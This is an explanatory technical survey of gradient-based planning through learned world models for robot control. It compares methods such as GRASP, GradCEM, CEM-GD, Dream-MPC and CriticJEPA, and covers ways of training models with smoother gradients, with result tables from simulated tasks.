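### Why GRASP still needs ordinary gradient steps

The fifth step uses the state gradients that the rest of the method avoids. Psenka and colleagues prove that no loss can remove the need for them entirely. Their theorem considers smooth losses that depend on the planned states, the actions and the model's predictions. No such loss can satisfy both of these conditions for every smooth model:

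- its minimisers are exactly the trajectories that obey the model and reach the goal;
- its gradient with respect to the states does not depend on the model's state Jacobian.

The proof uses a plan with two steps and one free state, $x_1$. Let $y_1 = f(x_1,u_1)$ be the second prediction. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_1$ contains

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\right)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_1}.$$

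Two models can make the same predictions at these points but have different Jacobians. The gradient can be the same for both only if $\partial L/\partial y_1$ is zero. This must hold everywhere, so the loss cannot depend on the second prediction. The loss is then the same for a model in which the second action reaches the goal and one in which it doesn't, so its minimisers cannot be the feasible trajectories of both models.

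GRASP's main updates quickly find a rough plan that may not be feasible, and ordinary gradient steps correct the actions using a real rollout of the model. Gradients can still explode in those steps, but the steps start from a better plan and GRASP takes fewer of them.

### Results by horizon

Psenka and colleagues tested GRASP with DINO-WM models on three simulated tasks: Push-T, moving a point through a maze, and moving a point past a wall. The planners did not replan during execution. The table gives success rates on Push-T over 500 trials and the median time of the successful trials. The horizon is measured in single commands, not model steps.

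| Horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35 s | 51.0%, 18 s | 15.0%, 598 s | 59.0%, 8.5 s |
| 50 | 30.2%, 96 s | 37.6%, 76 s | 4.2%, 1,115 s | 43.4%, 15 s |
| 60 | 7.2%, 83 s | 16.4%, 147 s | 2.0%, 232 s | 26.2%, 49 s |
| 70 | 7.8%, 156 s | 12.0%, 103 s | 0% | 16.0%, 80 s |
| 80 | 2.8%, 132 s | 6.4%, 161 s | 0% | 10.4%, 59 s |

At a horizon of 40, GRASP and CEM succeed about equally often, but GRASP takes a quarter of the time. From 50 onwards, GRASP has the highest success rate, and its lead over gradient descent is largest at 60. At 80, it fails in nine trials out of ten.

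GRASP has little advantage on shorter plans. With a horizon of 30, CEM solved 76 per cent of Push-T problems and GRASP solved 75.2 per cent, although GRASP took 9 seconds and CEM took 24. On the wall task at the same horizon, CEM solved every problem and GRASP solved 95 per cent.

These comparisons depend on how researchers set up the other planners. The LatCo baseline optimises states and actions directly, but in a different setting from the original method's. Gradient descent solved 88 per cent of Push-T problems at a horizon of 20 and 69 per cent at 30 in these tests, but 32 per cent at 25 in the experiments of Ziakas and colleagues, who also used DINO-WM. Psenka and colleagues describe their measure as success "under the learned world model", which leaves unclear whether they judged success by the simulator or by the model's own prediction. If they used the prediction, some successes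 could be model exploitation.

The ablations, all on Push-T at a horizon of 40, show how much GRASP relies on ordinary gradient steps:

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 59.0 |
| No ordinary gradient steps | 1.6 |
| 10 ordinary steps at a time instead of 25 | 48.0 |
| 50 ordinary steps at a time | 58.0 |
| No noise on the states | 54.8 |
| Twice the noise | 50.6 |
| Gradient allowed through the state input | 46.6 |

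Without ordinary steps, the method almost never produces a working plan. The noise adds only about 4 points. Psenka and colleagues treat the stopped gradient and the goal term as one component, so the last row does not separate their effects. They also added noise to ordinary gradient descent, and the best version of this reached 55.8 per cent, with a margin of 4.4 points. GRASP's advantage at this horizon is therefore mainly speed. The ablations do not show which component produces its larger lead at a horizon of 60.

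*GRASP*, an ICML presentation by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, reports later results on more simulated tasks. On a two-link reaching task, GRASP had a 70 per cent success rate, compared with 42 per cent for gradient descent and 38 per cent for CEM. The corresponding rates were 68, 50 and 64 per cent on Cube with 15 model steps, and 19, 6 and 12 per cent on MetaWorld reaching. The GRASP planner varied between tests. For Cube and MetaWorld, its noise and goal weight changed during the search, and in a further Push-T test CEM replaced the ordinary gradient steps.

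*stable-worldmodel* includes an implementation of GRASP, so other researchers can test it with their own models. GRASP has more settings to tune than plain gradient descent, including the noise level, the goal weight and the schedule of ordinary steps. Psenka and colleagues expect that many of these additions would become unnecessary if adversarial training or another method gave the model a smoother state space.

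## Combining gradient steps with sampling and learned proposals

A planner can keep ordinary shooting and give gradient descent a better starting plan, instead of optimising the intermediate states. In the earlier example, a gripper at 0 has to push a block from 1 to 2. Gradient descent starting at 0 never moves the gripper. Random actions with a standard deviation of 0.5 sometimes reach the block, but they push it all the way to 2 only about once in 32,000 samples. A planner can combine the two methods by running gradient descent from a sample that reaches the block. If that sample ends at 1.2, gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 moves it to 1.6, then to 1.8 and 1.9.

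CEM could also reach 2 by shifting its Gaussian over several rounds, but this kind of refinement gets harder as the plan includes more numbers. For steps short enough that the cost is nearly linear, the best of 248 random steps lowers the cost about 90 per cent as much as a gradient step of the same length if the plan has 6 numbers, but only about a quarter as much if it has 114. The gradient takes about as much computation as three rollouts. CEM makes up some of the difference by averaging its elites and repeating the search.

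### Gradient steps during and after CEM

*Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* introduced GradCEM, which applies gradients to every sampled plan:

1. Draw a set of plans from the current Gaussian.
2. Take one gradient step on each plan.
3. Score the changed plans and refit the Gaussian to the elites.
4. Keep the elites, replace the other plans with new samples and return to step 2.

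The first tests used a simulated point mass with exact derivatives. CEM's reward dropped sharply as the number of dimensions rose from 2 to 20. With several hard obstacles in the way, gradient descent alone got stuck, and GradCEM found better plans. In PlaNet's learned model, replacing CEM with GradCEM significantly raised the reward on a pendulum and a running robot, but the differences on four other tasks were not significant.

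These comparisons gave the planners equal numbers of plans and rounds, which favours GradCEM. If a gradient takes as much computation as three rollouts and scoring the updated plan takes one more, CEM could have tried four times as many plans with the same computation.

*CEM-GD* (Huang, Lale and colleagues, 2021) applies gradients only to the best plan that CEM finds. It samples 15,000 plans at the start of an episode, but only 50 at every later decision, around the previous plan. It then takes up to ten gradient steps on the best sample. A line search shrinks each step by a third until it improves the predicted reward. The large first sample matters because later decisions build on its result. In a small example with a barrier between the agent and its goal, the planner took the shorter way round more often as the number of initial samples grew.

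On four simulated tasks with 45-step plans, CEM-GD matched or beat CEM with 5,000 samples, and took an average of 2.2 to 2.6 seconds compared with 3.3 to 3.4 for CEM. But on two of the tasks, CEM did about as well with 500 samples, which took only 0.4 seconds. The gradient steps therefore saved time only on the running and humanoid tasks, where CEM needed the larger sample.

### Starting from a learned policy

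A trained policy can propose a plan without sampling. The hybrid planner in *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* starts from the output of Dreamer's policy and adjusts it with gradient steps to raise the predicted value. On two tasks with rare rewards, the average score rose from 609 to 726 on the first and from 640 to 701 on the second. The first gain is uncertain, since the scores had standard deviations of 337 and 237.

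Spieler and Behnke could not reproduce these results from the published details. In their tests, the hybrid scored below Dreamer's policy alone on three of four tasks, including 591 against 751 on a running task. They attribute this to its one-step horizon. Their own planner, Dream-MPC, plans over a longer horizon and takes one gradient step on each of five policy rollouts. With the same type of model, it scored 836 on the running task.

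The main tests of Dream-MPC used it in place of MPPI in already trained models. Some models came from TD-MPC2, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a latent dynamics model together with rewards, values and a policy. The others came from BMPC, a variant whose policy learns to imitate the planner. The table gives average scores on three sets of eight simulated tasks. The Meta-World figures are success rates.

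| Model and tasks | Policy alone | MPPI | Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC, DeepMind Control | 706 | 711 | 725 |
| BMPC, Meta-World | 83% | 58% | 79% |
| BMPC, HumanoidBench | 428 | 769 | 874 |
| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 367 | 657 | 433 |
| TD-MPC2, Meta-World | 38% | 67% | 62% |
| TD-MPC2, HumanoidBench | 224 | 761 | 379 |

With BMPC, Dream-MPC beat MPPI on all three sets and raised the mean normalised score over all 24 tasks by 20.5 per cent and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, by 26.7 per cent. But the policy alone did best on Meta-World, so some of Dream-MPC's advantage there may come from staying close to a good policy. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, Dream-MPC did better than the policy alone but fell far behind MPPI on two of the three sets.

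Dream-MPC also chooses the best of several rollouts, which can help even without gradients. With BMPC on a humanoid running task, the policy scored 458, the planner without its gradient step 496, and the full planner 531. On a humanoid reaching task, the scores were 2,117, 2,362 and 4,348, so the gradient step produced most of the gain. The gradient step may have hurt performance on a button-pressing task, where the success rate was 100 per cent for the policy, 97 per cent for the planner without the gradient step, and 67 per cent for the full planner, but the last figure had a standard deviation of 47 points.

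When Spieler and Behnke also used Dream-MPC to collect training data, it did slightly worse than MPPI on tasks with many action components. They attribute this to less exploration. MPPI's random samples sometimes lead to useful states that Dream-MPC would miss because it considers only a few plans close to the policy.

### Search error and ranking error

A better search helps only if the model assigns lower costs to better plans. Suppose CEM returns a plan with a predicted cost of 5. If the model would have given a cost of 3 to a plan that the search never tried, the planner has made a *search error*. If the robot would do better with a plan that the model scores at 6, the model has made a *ranking error*. Gradients of the predicted cost can reduce only search errors.

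Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, point out that ranking errors also affect CEM's search, because the model's ranking determines where CEM samples next. They measured this effect by replacing a single elite set. They used six independently trained models of a simulated walker and six of a running robot called Cheetah, with four saved starting states per model. At each state they drew 256 plans of 15 steps and split the search into two branches.

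In one branch, the model selected the 32 elites as usual. In the other, Cai and colleagues executed all 256 plans in the simulator and selected the 32 with the lowest real cost. Both branches then ran three more rounds with matched random numbers, using only the model to score plans and choose the final one.

The final plan had a lower real cost in the second branch for all 12 models, half of which had been set aside to check the result. The average reduction was 0.33 for the walker and 0.77 for Cheetah, as a fraction of the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real costs in the first sample. One poor selection can therefore still raise the plan's real cost three rounds later.

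These models left a lot of room for improvement. In an audit of four types of model, including the one in this experiment, the predicted order of two plans in the last round matched their real order 50 per cent of the time on the walker and 52 per cent on Cheetah. The replacement also requires a simulator, whereas a gradient-based planner on a robot can use only the model's own cost.

### Gradients against more samples at an equal budget

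Cai and colleagues then tested whether gradient steps improve control more than extra CEM samples do. They used 52 trained TD-MPC2 models covering 32 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. All plans were three steps long, and a learned value function estimated the return after the third step.

Their planner starts from the policy's plan and runs four rounds of CEM. In each round it samples 192 plans, copies the best eight and takes two gradient steps on every copy:

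$$u \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(u - \alpha\sqrt{D}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right).$$

Here $u$ is the whole plan, $D$ is the number of entries in it and $g$ is the gradient of the predicted cost. Before clipping, the root-mean-square change per entry is $\alpha$, regardless of the gradient's size. The planner scores the changed copies, adds them to the original 192 and refits the Gaussian to the best 32 of these 200 plans. Because it keeps the originals, a gradient step that overshoots does not destroy a good plan.

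To compare the planners, Cai and colleagues count a rollout as one unit and a gradient as three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Two gradient steps and a final score take 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 units per copy, or 56 for eight copies. With the 192 samples, a round takes 248 units. Four rounds and one evaluation of the policy's plan give

$$1 + 4\left[192 + 8(2\times 3 + 1)\right] = 993 = 1 + 4\times 248.$$

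The competing planner is therefore plain CEM with 248 samples per round. The comparison is in effect between 56 random plans and eight refined ones in each round.

On the same budget, CEM took a median of 8 milliseconds per decision and the gradient planner took 41, because its gradient steps have to run in sequence. With 32 episodes running at once, CEM took 25 to 26 milliseconds and the gradient planner took 41 to 42. Cai and colleagues did not test how well CEM would do with as much time as the gradient planner.

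Before the comparison, they had set apart ten models on which gradient refinement lowered the predicted cost by more than 0.1 compared with plain CEM. They call this reduction the *model gain*. Computing it takes no extra simulator runs once the starting states have been recorded. The results on 32 test episodes per model, in points out of 1,000, were:

| Group | Mean gain from gradients | 95% confidence interval |
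|---|---|---|
| Ten models with high model gain | 67.8 | 31.9 to 103.6 |
| Other 42 models | 0.2 | −2.9 to 3.4 |

All ten models in the first group had higher average scores with gradients, although one gained only 0.5 points. The largest gain was on a running dog, from 599 to 762. Many of the other 42 models already scored above 950 and had little room to improve. But some scored lower with gradients, including one for a hopping robot that lost about 41 points, with a standard error of 24.

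Tuning accounts for part of the difference. When the gradient planner used the initial sampling width that suited plain CEM, its mean gain in the first group was 44.9 points. Tuning the width together with the step size raised this to 67.8 and changed the result for one standing humanoid from a loss of 107 points to a gain of 60. Tuning covered 30 combinations of settings for the gradient planner and six widths for CEM. Seven of the ten models in the first group used the largest step size tested, so a larger one might have done better.

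### Predicting which models will benefit

The split between the groups suggests using gradients only when the model gain is high, but this rule failed a test on new models. On the first 28 models, the rank correlation between model gain and improvement in score was 0.82. Cai and colleagues then fixed their predictions for 24 new models, and the correlation fell to 0.16 (p = 0.45).

A simpler rule predicted a gain of more than 10 points whenever the model gain exceeded 0.1, and it was right for 22 of the 24. But always predicting no such gain would have been right for 20. Cai and colleagues also found the threshold by exploring the first 28 models. They fixed the groups before the final comparison, but most of the evidence in it comes from models whose earlier results they had seen.

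Nine of the ten models with high model gain control a dog or a humanoid, whose plans have 114 and 63 numbers respectively. The comparison of random and gradient steps at the start of this section gives a reason to expect gradients to help with plans this long. However, these bodies also differ from the others in other ways, such as how hard they are to balance. Across all 52 models, the correlation between model gain and improvement was 0.51, but it fell to about 0.24 after adjusting for either action dimension or type of body. Long plans also did not always lead to improvement. Plans for a standing dog had 114 numbers too, but the model gain was only 0.04 and the score was 14 points lower with gradients, with a standard error of 11.

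### CriticJEPA: learned proposals and a few gradient steps

After their AntMaze diagnosis, Liu and colleagues built CriticJEPA, a planner that replaces most of the search with learned proposals. Their baseline is the gradient planner from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), and both planners use the same trained world models.

H-JEPA has two or more levels, each with its own latent space. A prediction step at one level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level searches by gradient descent for a plan that reaches the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, success on AntMaze rose from 18 per cent with one level to 73 per cent with three. One reason is that latent distance, which serves as the cost, rises smoothly along the maze's corridors at higher levels. At the lowest level, it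 is almost constant far from the goal, so its gradient gives the search little guidance.

CriticJEPA keeps this hierarchy but changes how each level finds its plan. Liu and colleagues take segments from recorded trajectories and treat the state that each segment reached as its goal. They then train a network to propose actions for a given start and goal. Let $x_1$ be the recorded actions and $x_0$ Gaussian noise. The network sees a mixture of them,

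$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)x_0 + \tau x_1,$$

where $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$. To make a proposal, it starts from noise and follows its predicted direction in four steps. Different noise gives different proposals.

The world model rolls out all the proposals and the planner picks the one with the lowest cost. In the version with gradients, the planner first improves every proposal by a few steps on

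$$C(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2,$$

where $C$ is the planning cost, $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the original proposal, $d$ is the number of action values and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The second term penalises plans that move away from the proposal. It is a weak penalty, since changing every normalised action by 1 adds only 0.1 to a cost that is often above 20 in AntMaze. The small number of steps therefore probably does more to keep the plan close to its proposal. The final choice uses $C$ alone.

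Liu and colleagues tested both versions on three independently trained world models per row, with the following success rates in per cent:

| Task and levels | H-JEPA's gradient planner | One proposal | Best of many proposals | Five gradient steps, then best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, 3 | 67.6 | 44.7 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| Push-T, 2 | 43.3 | 34.7 | 52.0 | 57.3 |
| Push-T, 3 | 9.3 | 18.0 | 18.7 | 22.7 |
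| Cube, 2 | 49.3 | 100 | 100 | 92.0 |
| Cube, 3 | 48.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On Cube, a single proposal without any search succeeded every time, while H-JEPA's planner succeeded in about half of the episodes. The proposal network acts as a policy trained on recorded behaviour, and the recordings evidently contained the behaviour the task requires. The comparison shows that gradient search can fail often on tasks that are easy for a policy trained on the same data. It can't show whether search would improve a good policy, because the proposal alone already succeeded every time.

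Search is more useful on AntMaze and Push-T. Choosing among many proposals raised success on AntMaze by 34 points over a single proposal, and five gradient steps added another 10, even with fewer proposals. The gradient version also used 26 times less planning computation than H-JEPA. All the planners did poorly with the three-level Push-T models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because Push-T recordings are short and a three-level model can use only 58 per cent of the transitions available to a single-level one.

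The quality of the proposals also affects how well the model's predictions rank them. In the test with eight plans per state, the rank correlation between predicted and real error was 0.28 for proposals and −0.03 for plans from gradient search. On the 720 states from the earlier test, the best of 100 proposals had a real error of 20.2, while the lowest real error measured during gradient search was 22.8.

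The learned proposals mattered most at the lowest level. On one AntMaze model, using them only at that level, without gradient refinement, raised success from 72 to 85 per cent, while using them only at the upper levels lowered it to 63 per cent. Using them at every level gave 87 per cent and removed most of the computation. These gains depend on recordings of useful behaviour, because a network trained on random arm movements would mostly propose random movements.

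### When to spend computation on gradients

Gradient steps are most useful after another method has found a good starting plan, and the first few bring most of the benefit. Liu and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps on one AntMaze model while keeping the number of proposals fixed. The success rate was 84.0 per cent without gradient steps and 94.7 per cent with two, then fell to 93.3 per cent with five, 91.3 with ten and 90.7 with twenty.

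The planner may need to take these steps only at the end of the search. Cai and colleagues also tested a version that runs CEM normally and then refines the best plans once it finishes, with the same total budget. In a test of the first action on humanoid and dog tasks, this version did at least as well on average as refining plans in every round. It is also simpler to add to an existing planner.

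Whether gradients save time depends on the hardware and the size of the model. When Spieler and Behnke tested Dreamer-type models, PlaNet's CEM took 31 milliseconds per decision to make 120,000 model evaluations, while Dream-MPC took 45 milliseconds to make 75. Gradients are more likely to save time if the model is large enough to occupy the GPU or if many robots share the GPU. A fair test should therefore give each planner the same time on the hardware that will run it, and include the policy or a single proposal as a baseline.

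More gradient steps cannot help when ranking error is the main problem. In Cai and colleagues' initial tests, gradient steps lowered the predicted cost on 51 of the 52 models, but control improved little or not at all for most of those 51. If the predicted cost keeps falling but the robot's performance does not improve, the computation is better used to train the model.

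## Training a model whose gradients are usable

Further training helps a gradient-based planner only if it corrects how the predictions change with the action. The usual loss compares predictions with recorded outcomes and has no term for derivatives. If two recordings start from the same state with actions a distance $h$ apart, and the model's error on each is at most $\epsilon$, its average slope between the two actions can still be wrong by as much as $2\epsilon/h$. In the system $x' = 0.9x + 0.5u$, errors of 0.01 on actions 0.05 apart allow an average slope anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the slope at a single point can be further off. Demonstrations may contain only one action for a given state.

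Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, test whether a model's predictions respond to actions as real latent states do. They train one small network to infer the action from two successive real latent states, and another to infer it from a real state and the model's prediction of the next. They test each network on both kinds of data. For some models, the network trained on predictions easily recovers the action from predictions but fails on real transitions. In three simulated tasks, planning success depended much more closely on how well the action could be inferred from real transitions than on prediction loss. They planned with CEM, so this result does not test the model's gradients.

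The same inference can be part of training. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trains the encoder so that a second network can recover the action from successive latent states. This encourages the encoder to represent the parts of the scene that the agent controls. It also prevents collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same latent state and prediction becomes trivially perfect.

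### Retraining on the planner's own plans

Agrawal and colleagues start from trained DINO-WM models, keep the image encoder fixed and retrain only the predictor. They blame poor gradient planning on two things: the search moves into situations that the model has never seen, and the cost surface is rough. Their first method, Online World Modeling, addresses the unfamiliar situations:

1. Take a recorded trajectory and use its first and last states as start and goal.
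2. Plan between them by gradient descent through the current model.
3. Execute the planned actions in the simulator, starting from the recorded first state.
4. Encode the states that the simulator actually reached.
5. Add this corrected trajectory to a new dataset, train the model on it and repeat.

The method resembles DAgger, an imitation-learning technique in which an expert supplies the correct action for situations the learner gets into. Here, the simulator supplies the correct next state instead.

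That access is slow even in simulation. Simulating 25 commands took 0.7 to 4.5 seconds, depending on the task, while a model rollout took 0.03 seconds. For Push-T, Agrawal and colleagues used 6,000 corrected trajectories. At 25 commands each, these would take about 1.6 hours to simulate one after another, plus the time for 6,000 gradient searches. On a real robot, someone would have to restore the scene before every attempt. At a minute per attempt, 6,000 attempts would take 100 hours, and many of the plans would be bad, since the purpose is to find where the model is wrong.

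### Retraining on worst-case inputs

Adversarial World Modeling needs only the recorded data. It looks for small changes to the latent state and action that make the prediction worst, and trains the model on those:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\tilde z,\,\tilde a}\left\|z_{t+1} - f_\theta(\tilde z,\tilde a)\right\|^2\right],$$

where $\tilde z$ may differ from the recorded latent state $z_t$ by at most $\epsilon_z$ in any entry, and $\tilde a$ from the recorded action $a_t$ by at most $\epsilon_a$. For each batch, the algorithm is:

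1. Set both limits to a fraction of the standard deviation of the latent states or actions.
2. Draw random perturbations within the limits.
3. Compute the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the perturbations.
4. Move every entry by 1.25 times its limit in the direction that raises the error, and clip it to the limit.
5. Train the model to predict the original next state from the changed inputs.

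This takes two backward passes per update instead of one. Searching for the worst perturbation with two or three gradient steps brought no consistent gain over a single step.

A linear model shows why the method smooths the cost surface. If the model's error on a transition is $r$ and its action coefficient is $b$, the worst action change of size up to $\epsilon_a$ raises the squared error from $r^2$ to $(|r| + \epsilon_a|b|)^2$. The loss therefore penalises large derivatives with respect to the action. The same applies to the state input, whose derivatives Psenka and colleagues avoid using in most of GRASP's updates.

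Perturbing the action is risky because the real outcome would change with the action, while the training target stays the same. A large enough perturbation therefore teaches the model to ignore the action. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.5, the actions are Gaussian with variance 1, only the action is perturbed, and the rest of the model is exact. The best $b$ then stays at 0.5 until $\epsilon_a$ reaches about 0.8, shrinks after that, and is zero from about 1.25 onward. If the data are noisy, $b$ starts to shrink as soon as $\epsilon_a$ rises above zero.

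In an ablation on the Wall task, perturbing the latent state by half a standard deviation or more could reduce success considerably. Smaller perturbations, including none, worked about equally well, so some of the improvement on Wall may come from training for longer.

### Results on six tasks

The tests covered Push-T, a maze (PointMaze), Wall, a two-joint arm (Reacher), and two tasks in which a simulated arm pushes a rope or about a hundred small particles into a goal shape. All planners replanned after each model step. The first four rows give percentage success rates over 50 episodes. The last two give a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the final shape matched the goal.

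| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Particles | 74.1 | – | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Rope | 17.7 | – | 39.5 | 39.5 |

With adversarial training, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on five tasks and came close on the sixth. It took about a tenth of CEM's planning time on the three tasks that Agrawal and colleagues timed. But the last two columns of the table use different models. In the paper's first version, whose figures differ slightly, CEM with the adversarially trained model solved 92, 98 and 94 per cent of problems on the first three tasks, and the gradient planner solved 92, 94 and 94. Retraining had helped CEM too, so with the same model the gradient planner's advantage was speed.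 The gradient planner's results also depended on replanning. Without it, the planner solved 70 per cent of PointMaze problems with the retrained model, against 90 per cent for CEM with the original one.

Adversarial training also helps world models other than DINO-WM. With LeWorldModel, it raised the success rate of gradient planning from 72 to 82 per cent on Push-T and from 74 to 80 per cent on Wall.

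The online method did worse than its rationale suggests. The original Push-T model predicted the planner's trajectories less accurately than demonstrations. Online training reversed this, but the success rate stayed at 76 per cent, so better accuracy on the planner's trajectories was evidently not enough to improve planning. The first version of the paper presented the method as a success, but the current version concludes that it fails.

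### Straighter latent paths

Both of these methods leave the latent space as it is. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, change the encoder so that recorded trajectories follow straighter paths through it. Let $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ be the change in the latent state over one step. They add to the prediction loss the term

$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right),$$

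which is zero when two successive changes point the same way. The weight $\lambda$ is usually 0.1. For encoders that keep a grid of image features, they first combine the grid into a single vector with a small trained network, because the features of one patch can change abruptly when an object moves across it.

A curved latent trajectory can create a local minimum in the planning cost, as a wall does. If the trajectory turns by 30 degrees at every step, it runs around a circle, and a state six steps from the goal is 3.9 step lengths away in a straight line, while a state nine steps from the goal is only 2.7 away. A planner that starts nine steps away must therefore first increase its cost to make progress. If the path is straight and the steps are equal in length, the straight-line distance is proportional to the number of steps. In the mazes, latent distance after straightening closely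 matched the smallest number of steps to the goal, even though the training trajectories were far from the shortest.

The second argument concerns the condition number, the ratio of the cost's largest curvature to its smallest nonzero one. Gradient descent needs more steps as this ratio grows. For linear latent dynamics $z' = Az + Ba$, Wang and colleagues define $\varepsilon = \|A - I\|$, the greatest relative amount by which the latent state can change in a step without an action. If $B$ is invertible and $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the condition number $\kappa$ over a horizon $H$ satisfies

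$$\kappa \le \kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(H-1)}.$$

With a horizon of five and $\kappa(B) = 1$, the bound is 5 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 6,561 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The argument that straight paths lead to a small $\varepsilon$ is less rigorous than the theorem, because straightness controls $A - I$ only along the directions that the recorded trajectories take. For example, a point moving at constant velocity follows a straight path in position and velocity, but its $\varepsilon$ is 1, so the bound gives no information.

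The experiments used goals 25 commands (five model steps) away. The next table gives success rates without replanning, in per cent, averaged over three sets of 50 episodes. "Trained features" means that a small trained network compresses each patch from 384 numbers to 8.

| Task | Gradient, frozen DINOv2 features | Gradient, trained features | Gradient, trained and straightened | CEM, trained and straightened |
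|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.7 | 80.0 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| U-shaped maze | 35.3 | 44.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Medium maze | 40.8 | 72.0 | 82.7 | 86.7 |
| Push-T | 56.0 | 70.0 | 77.3 | 80.0 |

On three of the four tasks, training the features helped more than the straightening term did, partly because the prediction loss alone straightens the paths somewhat, since a straight path is easier to predict. The straightening term helped most in the U-shaped maze, where states on opposite sides of the barrier look alike but are many steps apart. With replanning, the gradient planner solved every Wall and U-maze problem and 85 per cent of Push-T problems. CEM did as well or slightly better, but took about ten times as long.

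Straightening did not solve long-horizon pushing: with goals 50 commands away and replanning, success on Push-T was 27 per cent with trained features and 24 per cent with straightening. In the medium maze, success rose from 72 to 88 per cent. The latent distance between two states is also the same in both directions, which suits mazes better than tasks where some changes cannot be undone.

A straight path can also be a sign of a poor representation. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* compared three models on the Cube task from the OGBench collection. The straightness score is the average cosine between successive latent changes:

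| Model | Straightness | Planning success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 74 |
| Trained to recover actions | 0.62 | 85 |
| Trained to recover actions and physical states | 0.55 | 87 |

LeWorldModel's latent changes were concentrated in fewer directions. On average, 17 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the squared length of the changes in a trajectory, against about 30 and 33 for the other two models. In the extreme case of a single direction, every step is either forward or back, so straightness is close to 1 if reversals are rare, however little the latent space represents. The finding shows that straightness is a bad criterion for choosing between models. It is not evidence that the straightening loss harms gradient planning, because none of the three models used that loss and all the planning used CEM.

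### Bilinear latent dynamics

Pariente and colleagues restrict the predictor itself. Their latent dynamics are

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + M(z_t)\,a_t.$$

In a bilinear model, $M(z)$ would be $B + Cz$, where $Cz$ stands for a matrix whose entries are weighted sums of the latent state. They normalise this matrix so that its columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and multiply it by a constant matrix $R$. The result is no longer strictly bilinear, but an action now moves the latent state by the same distance wherever the robot is, so one-step action derivatives cannot vanish while $R$ is invertible. The formula also gives the action directly from two latent states,

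$$a_t = M(z_t)^{\dagger}\left(z_{t+1} - Az_t\right),$$

and a second loss term penalises the difference between this and the recorded action. Unlike Ivashkov and colleagues, they need no separate network to prevent collapse.

The structure suits Gauss-Newton planning, which approximates the predicted end point as a linear function of the plan. In a strictly bilinear model, the end point is a linear function, plus a constant, of any one action when the others are fixed, so the approximation is inexact only because actions at different steps interact. The normalisation weakens this property, but the next state still depends linearly on the current action.

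The planner that Pariente and colleagues tested differs from this design in several ways. They estimate the Jacobian without backpropagating through the model, by changing the plan slightly and running all the altered rollouts in one batch. They make the five commands within each model step vary together, which reduces a Push-T plan from 50 variables to 10. They also train an extra network after the main model to correct its remaining errors, mostly for tasks with contact. This network cannot correct errors along the main directions in which actions move the latent state, so the model has difficulty representing a robot pressed against a wall, whose commands have no effect.

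Out of 100 episodes per task, the planner solved all 100 in TwoRoom (a navigation task with a wall and a door), 99 in Cube, 90 in Push-T and 75 in Reacher. Planning took 0.7 to 3.1 seconds per episode, while CEM with LeWorldModel or the sensorimotor model took minutes, and as many as 32. When the goals were 75 commands away, planning took 6.5 seconds with the bilinear model, about 22 minutes with the sensorimotor model and nearly 1.4 hours with LeWorldModel.

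These comparisons change the model and the planner together, but Pariente and colleagues also ran each planner on each model. With the bilinear model, CEM reached competitive success rates but was far slower than Gauss-Newton, so the speed comes from the planner. Gauss-Newton did worse on the other two models, so its success also depends on the model's structure. Speed made the largest difference when the goal moved at random and the controller had to act 20 times a second. The bilinear model with Gauss-Newton was then compared with the better of the two other models, which used a faster version of CEM. Its success rate was 68 per cent against 46 on TwoRoom, 77 against 47 on Push-T, 71 against 45 on Reacher and 93 against 63 on Cube.

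### Smoother models for training policies

Georgiev and colleagues found that a smoother model of a thrown ball led to a better throw. They also tested how much smoothness to build into a world model by training three models of the four-legged Ant robot, one with ReLU activations, one with the smoother Mish activation, and one with Mish and SimNorm. Each increase in smoothing made the model's predictions worse but improved the final policy. Policies trained through the less regularised models improved faster at first but levelled off at lower rewards.

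A second test made the simulated contacts of a hopping robot stiffer. SHAC, which differentiates the simulator, then earned 48 per cent less reward. Policies trained through the learned model were unaffected and earned 17 per cent more reward than PPO, which uses no simulator derivatives.

They then took a world model with 48 million parameters that covers up to 80 tasks, and trained a separate policy through it for each task in about ten minutes. Each new task therefore needs another policy. These policies earned up to 27 per cent more reward than TD-MPC2, which plans at every decision. This is evidence that the model's derivatives are useful over the 16 steps used in training. The tests did not include using gradients to adjust individual plans, which can follow a local error that averages out when a policy trains on many states.

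### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

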